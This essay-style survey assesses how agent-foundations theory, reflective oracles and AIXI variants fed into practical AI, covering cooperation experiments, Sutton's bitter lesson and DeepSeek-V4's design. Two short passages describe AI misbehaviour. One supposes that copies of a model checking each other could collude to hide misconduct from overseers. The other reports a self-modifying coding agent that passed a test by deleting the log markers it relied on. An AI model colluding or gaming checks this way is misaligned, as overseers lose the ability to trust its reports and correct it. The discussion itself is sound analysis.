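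A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the players reason about each other. Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and each has a list of strategies the other might be using. Ann works out her best strategy from her list. If that strategy isn't on Ben's list, he can add it, but this changes his beliefs and perhaps his best strategy. His new strategy may not be on Ann's list, and if she adds it, hers may change too. They need lists that already contain the best strategies of players who hold those lists.

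AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the environments it considers don't include a world with a second AIXI in it. Ordinary programs are computable, but if two of them each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a solution, the reflective oracle, in 2015, a year after Fallenstein co-wrote MIRI's agenda. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Normally an oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult it, so answering those questions requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?"

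A contrary program shows why this seems impossible. It queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 50%, then does the opposite. Any fixed answer is wrong, because a yes makes the program output 0 and a no makes it output 1. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the definition allows either answer at that threshold. Logical induction deals with the sentence about its own price in a similar way, by finding a self-consistent value.

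In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) applied reflective oracles to agents like AIXI. They considered all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate, and proved that such a program can also carry out the best strategy for an agent uncertain among those environments. The environments therefore include ones containing other equally powerful agents, so each agent can have a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability to how the others actually behave.

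*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) extended the solution to games whose rules the players may not know. It also constructed an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can generally tell when they have settled. This is closer to what real computers can do than an arbitrary oracle is, but an engineer still couldn't use it to choose a move by a deadline.

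### Agents that predict their own moves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use these results in a theory of how learning agents should deal with each other. Most of the team works at Google, including Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. They start from a practical weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes an agent do more of what worked in the past, which is sensible in a stable environment but less so when other agents are also learning and changing their behavior. To predict those agents well, an agent has to consider that they are also predicting it.

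Meulemans and colleagues' agent uses a single model for itself and the world. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions along with what it will observe, and treats each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends cooperating with a sufficiently similar twin. They prefer it partly because today's large AI models also predict what follows what, and it is hard to extract causal relationships from them.

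One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies that don't know they are copies. Each cares only about the current round, so neither can cooperate in the hope of a later reward. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Against a copy, cooperating is worth 1 point more than defecting, because the copy does the same. Against an unrelated player, it is worth 1 point less, whatever that player does. An agent should therefore cooperate once it is more than 50% sure that the other player is a copy.

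Suppose each agent starts out 10% sure that it is playing a copy of itself, and thinks that the chance an unrelated player would have defected every time halves with each round. The copies make identical moves, so every round is evidence that they are copies.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated player would have defected every time | Belief that the other player is a copy | Next move |
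|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 12.5% | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 6.25% | 64% | Cooperate |

From the fifth round on, the agents cooperate, but this depends heavily on their initial beliefs. If they start out believing that 20% of unrelated players always defect, the figure in the second column never falls below 20%, their belief that the other is a copy never rises above 36%, and they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues defend a strong initial belief in copies on grounds of simplicity. Describing a world with two identical agents takes roughly half the length needed for two different agents of similar complexity, because one description serves for both. This gives an ideal agent that favours short descriptions a reason to start with that belief, but it doesn't show that a trained network would.

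### What the theory proves

In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses its best strategy assuming the others' strategies stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which the players share an assumption about how their strategies depend on each other, and each chooses its best action given that assumption. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium because each twin expects that if it defected, the other would too. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, the players may make different assumptions, as long as their observations never contradict their beliefs.

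There is a proof that certain agents that model themselves and one another eventually come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, provided that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, their play comes close to an ordinary embedded equilibrium.

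Neither result guarantees that the agents will do well. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign of a terrible universe, so it never departs and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic strategy and environment, some beliefs of this sort make the strategy look best. Mutual defection can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium.

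An ordinary agent, which treats itself as separate from its environment, can reach the same cooperation when players see only part of what happens and must learn the rules. It cooperates because it wrongly believes that its move causes the other player to copy it. In such settings, the subjective equilibria of the two kinds of agent are mathematically the same. The embedded agent has a more accurate explanation of why it cooperates, but an engineer who only wants cooperation could use either kind.

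Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, on average, an agent that takes similarities into account predicts at least as well as one that ignores them. But the average is weighted by the agent's own initial beliefs, so the result is reassuring only if those beliefs are reasonable.

To provide the grain of truth, they extend the reflective oracle to agents that model themselves as part of the universe. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which gives access to the forecasts of an ideal predictor. This predictor averages over programs that can themselves consult its forecasts. Agents that use the inductor must all start from the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

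Both constructions are uncomputable and assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agents a "precomputed consistency" that separately built systems wouldn't have. They expect any practical version to lose the grain of truth and don't know how much of the benefit it would keep. How an agent can safely modify itself, part of Demski and Garrabrant's problem of robust delegation, also remains open.

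### What Google took from agent foundations

Meulemans and colleagues' citations show that their work draws on agent foundations. They cite the work on embedded agency and reflective oracles, Barasz and colleagues' programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory.

| Earlier work | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Demski and Garrabrant | The aim of treating an agent as part of its world, and a list of unsolved problems |
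| Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano | The reflective oracle |
| Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein | A solution to the grain-of-truth problem for agents that stand apart from their environment |
| Wyeth and colleagues | A similar result for self-predicting agents, reached at about the same time |
| Barasz and colleagues | An example of cooperation between programs that can inspect each other |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A decision theory whose cooperative results the Google team tries to reproduce without logical counterfactuals |

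These works contribute mathematics as well as vocabulary. The proofs use the reflective oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues call a "landmark mathematical construction". But much of the theory comes from elsewhere. The ideal agent comes from Hutter, the convergence results extend those of Kalai and Lehrer, and the embedded equilibrium draws on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibria". Evidential decision theory, which produces the cooperation, is decades older than MIRI's agenda.

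### Training networks to cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested a practical method inspired by the theory. The agents were small recurrent networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example of the two copies.

Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

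The new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a single network to predict the agent's actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value of each action. It then shifts its predicted behaviour slightly towards the better action.

Suppose the network predicts a 50% chance that the agent will cooperate, and the simulations value cooperation 10 points above defection. With the settings Weis and colleagues used, the agent cooperates with a probability of 52.5%. They then retrain the network on the old and new games together, which raises its predicted chance of cooperation slightly, and the next adjustment starts from there. They repeated this for 30 phases, adding 20,000 games each time.

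PPI agents learned to cooperate with each other. The results come from ten runs with different random seeds. Weis and colleagues then made two changes to find out what the cooperation depended on:

- They told the agents at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner. The agents ended up defecting.
- They removed the fixed strategies, so that learners met only other learners. These agents also ended up defecting. For PPI, this version also replaced the initial training games with games of purely random moves, so it differed from the original in more than the choice of opponents.

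Weis and colleagues attribute both results to the need to identify an opponent during the game. An agent that must do this learns to adapt to the opponent's behaviour, which leaves it open to extortion. The opponent can make cooperation just rewarding enough for the agent to continue, while defecting often enough to take the larger share. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more.

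The researchers tested the explanation in stages. A PPI agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to adapt within a game. When they froze that agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. Two of these extorting agents, trained against each other, then became more cooperative. The explanation comes from earlier research on agents that anticipate each other's learning, and doesn't depend on reflective oracles or embedded equilibria.

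### An ordinary learner also cooperated

The most important comparison for deciding credit is with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method from 2016. An A2C agent chooses actions and estimates how much reward to expect, and training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected. The agent doesn't predict its own behaviour as part of the world or simulate future rounds. Weis and colleagues trained A2C agents against the same mixture of opponents, and these agents also learned to cooperate. Both changes that made PPI agents defect also made the A2C agents defect.

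The mixture of opponents therefore explains the cooperation better than PPI does. A developer who had never heard of embedded agency could have obtained the main result by training ordinary agents against varied opponents. This fits the bitter lesson, in which Sutton named "multiple agents" among the things researchers shouldn't build into a system. Here, a general learning method coped with other agents without any built-in theory of them.

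PPI may be more stable than A2C. In the last stage, where two extortionists trained against each other, some pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. But A2C did better in the stage before, where its extortionist earned a reward of about 1.25, compared with about 0.9 for PPI. In these stages, agents also played against others trained by the same method, so the PPI and A2C agents faced different opponents. The results suggest PPI is worth testing further, but they don't show that it is better.

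The experiments also don't test the theory's most distinctive claim, that similar agents can cooperate even when neither can reward or punish the other later. Classical game theory also allows self-interested players to cooperate in a long repeated game, because each can respond to the other's earlier moves. A better test would train agents in many kinds of games, then have copies play a single round of a new one, with no interaction before or after. If agents trained to predict themselves cooperated more than equally capable ordinary agents, and still defected against unrelated opponents, the concept of embedded equilibria would have helped someone build a better system.

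The agents that knew they were facing another learner would have had some reason to cooperate because they were similar, yet they defected. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the learners had separate weights and so weren't copies, and neither PPI nor A2C performs the ideal reasoning that the proofs require.

### Whether cooperation is a capability

Meulemans and colleagues present cooperation partly as a capability. Companies are deploying many agents based on the same model, and agents that recognize their similarity might coordinate with little communication, which could let a group achieve more as it grows. Meulemans and colleagues also hope that AI systems will be able to represent people in negotiations, where mutual defection would leave everyone worse off.

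A method that lets a group of agents do a job better, or equally well with fewer messages, is a capability insight. Its usefulness depends on the agents' goals. If a company gives all its agents the same reward, they don't face a prisoner's dilemma, though they may still have trouble coordinating. Similarity matters most when agents serve different people or have separate rewards.

Cooperation between copies can also make a system less safe. Suppose a company has one copy of a model check another's work, and both would rather avoid scrutiny. A checker that reasons evidentially may conclude that if it overlooks the other's misconduct, the other will do the same when their roles are reversed. The same ability that helps them cooperate in a negotiation would then help them deceive their overseers. This ability makes a system safer only if the people affected by the agents also benefit from the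 cooperation.

Embedded agency gets grade 2 because of PPI, which Weis and colleagues describe as a practical approximation of the agents in the Google theory. The clearest influence is PPI's use of one network to predict both the agent and its world. The grade is generous, because PPI is also a variation on a 2018 reinforcement learning method and resembles other systems that plan with learned models. It isn't grade 3 because agents trained with A2C also learned to cooperate. Reflective oracles get no separate grade because they appear only in the proofs, not in the trained agents.

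## Older theories of agency and the reach of the bitter lesson

MIRI's agenda dates from 2014, so agent foundations has had only about twelve years to influence anyone. Older theories of agency have had longer, and four of them eventually led to programs that run. In each case, the builders gave up part of what made the theory attractive.

### From Bellman's equation to Atari

In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman studied decisions that affect later decisions. He defined the value of a situation as the total reward an agent can expect from it if it acts as well as possible from then on. The value V of a situation s is therefore

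V(s) = max over actions a of [ reward for a + expected V(next situation) ].

Suppose a driver can take a job that pays 2 and ends in a town worth 5, or one that pays 4 and ends in a town worth 1. The first option is worth 7 and the second 5, so the driver's present position is worth 7. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, calculates such values for every situation and so finds the best policy. But the agent has to know exactly how its world works and have time to go through every situation, and backgammon, for example, has about 10^20 positions.

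Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, needs neither. The agent starts with rough estimates of value and corrects each one by comparing it with the next. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton gives the example of capturing a piece in chess, which raises the player's estimated chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that caused it. If the estimate goes from 50% to 60%, and the learner moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards the next, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 51%. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro combined this rule with a small neural network in TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. Sutton regards AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as mostly a much larger version of TD-Gammon with a new kind of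 search.

DeepMind's deep Q-network applied a related rule to video games, estimating the value of each joystick action from the pixels on the screen. In 2015, DeepMind reported that the same design, trained separately on each of 49 Atari games, achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them.

By then few of Bellman's guarantees still applied. An agent that stores its values in a table will find the right ones given enough experience, but values estimated by a neural network can grow without bound. DeepMind's researchers kept the network stable by retraining it on stored records of earlier play and by taking its training targets from an older copy of the network. They relied on experiments to show that this worked. In 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, so the benchmark is now saturated.

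### Regret and poker

A different theory deals with opponents who adapt. A player's regret for an action is how much better the player would have done by always choosing it. In the 1950s, James Hannan and David Blackwell showed that a player can drive average regret towards zero whatever the opponent does. One simple way to do this is regret matching, in which the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret. For example, someone who plays rock against paper loses a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point, so their regrets are 1 and 2, and the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If two players with opposed interests both follow this rule, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

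Poker has far too many complete strategies for a player to track regret for each. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta, where Sutton also worked, introduced counterfactual regret minimization. The method tracks regret separately at each decision point, and they proved that keeping all of these regrets small keeps the overall regret small. In 2015, another Alberta team used a faster variant to solve two-player limit hold'em for practical purposes. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per game against the resulting strategy. The calculation took about 900 years of processor time.

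No-limit poker is too large for this. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, first solved a simplified version of the game and then worked out the details during play. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, although the convergence proof covers only two players. Computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $150 on rented computers. Noam Brown, who helped build both programs and later joined OpenAI, has since recorded an episode titled "Why Game Theory Didn't Lead to General Intelligence" for Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*.

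### A small AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues investigated whether AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, could guide the design of a practical one. AIXI learns by averaging the predictions of all programs and plans by considering every possible future up to some horizon. The team's agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both methods with approximations.

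The agent averages over trees instead of programs. Each tree predicts the next bit of experience from the bits just before it. The simplest tree ignores the past, and another checks only whether the last bit was a 0 or a 1. There are 5 trees that look back at most two bits and 458,330 that look back at most five. Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. Context tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm from 1995, calculates the average in time proportional to the number of bits, so the agent could look back 96 bits on most of the test problems. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

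Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on eight small problems. It matched or beat both on all of them, even though the team had tuned U-Tree separately for each problem. The table gives the resources MC-AIXI-CTW needed for nearly optimal play on five of the problems.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per move | Search time per move |
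|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Finding which of two doors hides a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| The same, but the agent must stand up first | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |

The agent also learned to play a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It found food and ran from ghosts, but never learned to chase them after eating a power pill.

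The agent lost most of AIXI's generality. It does badly in any world that short trees can't predict, and Veness and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. They also had to give up AIXI's method of exploring, which seeks information exactly when the benefit justifies it. Calculating this was intractable, so their agent tried random actions instead, less often over time. The deep Q-network, which learned from pixels a few years later, used neither the trees nor the average over them, although Joel Veness and David Silver worked on both agents.

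### Learning from random programs

Researchers have recently also used Solomonoff's half of AIXI to generate training data. A monkey that types bits at random has one chance in 2^1,000,000 of typing a million zeros. If the bits are run as a computer program instead, 200 of them might be enough to print a million zeros, so the chance rises to one in 2^200. The output of random programs is therefore full of patterns, and a network can learn to recognize them before it sees any real data.

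In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Hutter, trained neural networks on the output of random programs and showed that this can approximate Solomonoff's ideal learner. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Bloem used a simpler data source, passing random characters through neural networks with random weights, and trained a transformer to predict the output.

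The theory behind this concerns mixtures of data sources. If a mixture gives one source a weight of w, compressing data from that source with the mixture takes at most log2(1/w) more bits than compressing it with the source itself. For a weight of 1/1,024, that is at most 10 extra bits in total, or a thousandth of a bit per character over 10,000 characters. The theory assumes that the data came from some computation, so it does not contradict the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible task.

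Bloem tested the transformer on six simple datasets without further training. It beat random guessing on all six, and on some it also beat a Markov model, which predicts each character from the few before it. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones. Bloem then trained the models on real data, including natural language and code, and the pre-training made them learn faster and generalize better.

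But the guarantee applies to the mixture, which a transformer only imitates. On some of Bloem's artificial datasets, the transformer doesn't yet beat the Markov model, although their construction guarantees that a better solution exists. Nobody can sample from Solomonoff's full mixture either, because some programs never stop. Bloem describes the method as trading computation for data, so a developer with plenty of relevant text might gain nothing from it. Research on the idea continues, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on pre-training "with zero data".

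### A Gödel machine that runs tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search for proofs. Such proofs are very hard to find. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until language models became capable agents.

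*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent edits its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive, and the system picks parents for the next generation from the whole archive, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

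SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility. Epoch AI rates the version with human-checked problems "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. This doesn't explain the improvement, since the first and last agents faced the same tests, but a score of 50% means less than it did in 2025.

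Dropping the proofs also removed the guarantee that every change is an improvement. In an experiment meant to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools, one version scored well by deleting the log markers that the test relied on. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also less self-referential than Schmidhuber's, because it can't alter the procedure that selects parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Others, such as Hyperagents, can edit the improvement procedure too.

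This case is the closest to MIRI's programme, one branch of which asked how an agent that relies on proof could trust a smarter successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need to answer that question for its purpose, and doesn't, because it measures the successor's performance instead of relying on proof.

### The argument from the bitter lesson

Theories of agency have therefore produced capability. Someone who cites Sutton's essay against agent foundations can accept this and still argue as follows:

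1. Over the past 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods that depend on built-in human knowledge.
2. The same will be true in future.
3. A theory of agency is built-in human knowledge.
4. So AI systems based on theories of agency will lose to systems that scale.

Critics have mostly attacked Sutton's reading of history. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, for example into designing convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the same year that built-in knowledge is unnecessary when data is plentiful but has to fill the gaps when data is scarce. Two of Sutton's four cases are games, in which a program can generate all the data it needs by playing itself.

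In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) makes a similar point about language. Nobody can remove human knowledge from a language model, because human knowledge is much of what it models. Artificial examples can teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summary still have to come from people.

These objections limit the lesson but don't overturn it. Brooks is right that people designed convolution, but it is a much more general assumption than the hand-made features it replaced. Scarce data is a good reason to build in knowledge about a particular subject, but theories of agency don't supply that kind of knowledge.

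### Sutton on language models

Sutton does not consider the success of large language models the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, though many people do. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make them another approach that relied on human knowledge and lost. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he calls them both a positive and a negative example, because they allowed an enormous increase in scale but the finite supply of internet data may eventually hold them back.

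Sutton's deeper complaint is that a language model has no goal. It learns what a person would say, and in ordinary conversation it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. Patel answered that models trained further by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they clearly had the goal of solving the problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. The distinction is fair, but in drawing it he concedes that a model can start from human text and then learn by trial and error, at least where its answers can be checked.

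Sutton is just as critical of synthetic data, which he calls "a big mistake" because any program that generates it will be far simpler than the real world. His co-founder Khurram Javed adds that human experts have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. Javed's objection applies only in part to Bloem's random computations, because no expert chooses their content, but they aren't experience of the world either. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* notes that Sutton's argument is about simulating people and physical systems, not generating training examples as such. It also reports the best-known reply, from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing. Sutton wants something more like an animal, but Karpathy considers refining the ghosts a legitimate path.

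Sutton also does not insist that the lesson will continue to hold. Patel asked him what would happen once AI systems could do AI research. The supply of researchers would then grow with computing power, so careful hand-designed solutions might scale as well as anything else. Sutton answered that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. If AI systems become good at proving theorems about agents, the contrast between theory and scale will weaken further.

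### Whether a theory of agency is built-in knowledge

The third step of the argument is the weakest. The knowledge that failed in Sutton's cases was about a particular subject, such as chess openings or the shape of the vocal tract. AIXI contains no such knowledge. Its formula combines a search through possible futures with learning from experience, the two methods Sutton recommends, and assumes unlimited computation for both. Temporal-difference learning also contains no facts about backgammon.

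Counterfactual regret minimization is a harder case for Sutton because it rests on a theory of how agents with opposed interests should play, and he included "multiple agents" among the things that people should not build in. But it learns by playing against itself, improves with more computation, and needs no human advice about bluffing. So a theory of what to learn from other agents seems compatible with the bitter lesson, even if a description of how they behave is not.

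Sutton's own work supports this reading. He describes an agent as having four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that predicts reward, a perception component that represents the current situation, and a model of what actions lead to. *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, describes how such an agent could invent its own abstractions, set itself tasks based on them and plan with the results. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, the design assumes that every goal amounts to maximizing a single number, and it cannot yet be built because it requires networks that can keep learning reliably without forgetting. Sutton's theory of agency is therefore unfinished, like those in agent foundations.

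Sutton doesn't think computation is enough, either. In IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, an interview in German translation, he says that more computing power helps but isn't central to intelligence. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that when he founded the company in July 2026, he said deep learning methods "need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". He also told Sequoia Capital's hosts that the bitter lesson allows for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation.

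Sutton and Javed's recent "big world hypothesis" resembles embedded agency. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains other agents. Demski and Garrabrant start from almost the same observation and look for principles of good reasoning for an agent in this position. Sutton concludes that no agent can be anywhere near optimal, so it has to approximate severely and never stop learning. The two approaches are compatible, but Sutton's leads more directly to experiments.

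### Why these theories paid

A better argument against agent foundations comes from comparing its results with the theories that succeeded. Each of those could be approximated with little computation. A temporal-difference learner does a small amount of arithmetic per move, and regret matching needs little more than a running total for each action. Even AIXI became usable on small problems once context tree weighting made it practical to average over an astronomical number of trees. The approximations also gave measurable results from the start, so engineers could find out which parts of the theory mattered and discard the rest. For example, Veness and colleagues found that a much cruder planner did almost as well as their tree search in most of the problems they tried, and so learned that an accurate model mattered more than better planning.

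Most of the alignment-motivated results don't have these advantages. Logical induction has no known fast approximation that keeps its distinctive properties, functional decision theory doesn't define the quantity an approximation would estimate, and the theorems on natural latents don't provide a training method. The main exception is the Google team's theory of agents that predict themselves, which led to a small trainable agent, though ordinary reinforcement learning also produced the same cooperation.

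Age explains some of this difference. About five decades passed between Hannan's and Blackwell's work on regret and counterfactual regret minimization, and more than two between the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 1970, someone could have made every criticism of Solomonoff induction that people now make of logical induction. But Bellman's method solved small practical problems within a few years, and no result in agent foundations has had even that much early success. Cheaper computing won't help a theory that has no approximation to run.

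Reinforcement learning gets grade 4 because developers use it to refine deployed chatbots such as ChatGPT, as IBM's interview with Sutton mentions. Regret minimization gets grade 3 for its poker programs, which beat every earlier method but aren't part of a frontier model. AIXI gets grade 3 through MC-AIXI-CTW, though only on small problems and against the methods of 2009. Universal pre-training gets grade 3 if real data is the scarce resource and grade 2 if computation is, because the models it beat hadn't received the extra computation. The Gödel machine gets grade 2 because the Darwin Gödel Machine, though it outperforms versions that can't modify themselves, leaves out the proof search, which was the original part of Schmidhuber's theory. These grades count only towards the wider scopes, not towards agent foundations proper.

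## What deployed models are made of and where their gains came from

Reinforcement learning is the only theory of agency so far with a clear place in deployed models. Another way to look for the influence of agent foundations is to trace each part of a deployed model back to its source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they build their flagship models, but several Chinese companies publish their models' weights and long technical reports.

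### The parts of DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one of the most detailed reports, describes two language models. The company DeepSeek estimated that the larger model was three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. The table lists the main parts of this larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Part | Where the idea came from | Theory or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google's work on machine translation, 2017 | Experiment |
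| Mixture of experts | A 1991 paper on networks that divide up a task | Mostly experiment |
| Compressed attention | DeepSeek's own work on long texts | Experiment |
| Constrained hyper-connections | A recent network design and a matrix algorithm from 1967 | Both |
| Muon optimizer | A blog post, 2024 | Both |
| 33 trillion tokens of training data | Years of collecting and filtering text | Experiment |
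| Reinforcement learning | Older theory and DeepSeek's own variant | Both |
| Distillation from specialist models | Work on copying one network's skills into another | Experiment |
| Adjustable reasoning length | OpenAI's o1 model, 2024 | Experiment |
| Tool use | Trials of different formats for commands | Experiment |

In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 such experts per layer and uses six for each token, plus one that handles every token, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any given token. Its competitors have a similar design. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 743 billion parameters and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 was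 very near the frontier at its release.

Compressed attention reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. After a million tokens, ordinary attention compares the next token with all of them. Most layers in DeepSeek's model alternate between two methods that compress the earlier text first. One compresses it to a quarter of its length, about 250,000 entries, and selects the 1,024 most relevant. The other compresses it by a factor of 128 and uses all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. At this length, the model uses 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10% as much memory for earlier text.

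Hyper-connections are a case where mathematics was used directly in a large model. In an ordinary transformer, a shortcut carries each layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Hyper-connections widen the shortcut into several streams and let the network mix them between layers, but this often made training unstable. If the mixing enlarges the signal by 10% at each of 61 layers, it ends up about 335 times too large. DeepSeek therefore forces the mixing weights into a table with no negative entries, in which every row and every column adds up to 1. It follows from linear algebra that applying such tables never enlarges the signal, however many are applied in sequence. To produce each table, DeepSeek uses an algorithm from 1967 that rescales the columns and rows in turn, and repeats this 20 times.

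When training became unstable, DeepSeek's engineers stabilized it by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the network's weights and by cutting off extreme values. DeepSeek says it doesn't yet understand why these methods work.

An optimizer determines how the weights change after each batch of data. Muon adjusts the proposed changes so that a few directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in a blog post, which papers such as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) still cite as its source. Within two years DeepSeek was using it to train most of V4's parameters. A mathematical idea from outside the big companies can evidently reach a very large model quickly if engineers can test it.

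After the main training, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. Its reinforcement learning method compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer is then 1.73 standard deviations above average and each wrong one is 0.58 below, and training makes the right ones more likely. DeepSeek finally trained one model to imitate more than ten specialists. Users can choose among three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek produced by penalizing length differently during training.

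### What the reference list can show

DeepSeek's reference list has no entry under Critch, Demski, Fallenstein, Garrabrant or Hubinger. The Hutter in the list is Frank Hutter, who co-wrote a paper on an optimizer, not Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI.

The missing citations prove little, since the reference list also has no entry under Bellman or for the 1991 paper on mixtures of experts, and V4 depends on both. Jan Leike, who worked on the grain-of-truth problem in 2016, also co-wrote a 2021 paper on code-writing models that DeepSeek cites. He could have brought something from the earlier work to the later without citing it, though nothing suggests that he did.

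The parts of deployed models are better evidence than the citations. Each part has a known source in machine learning, mathematics or engineering, and would exist in the same form if nobody had worked on agent foundations. MesaNet's layer, the nearest candidate so far, isn't one of these parts.

### Which ideas saved the most computation

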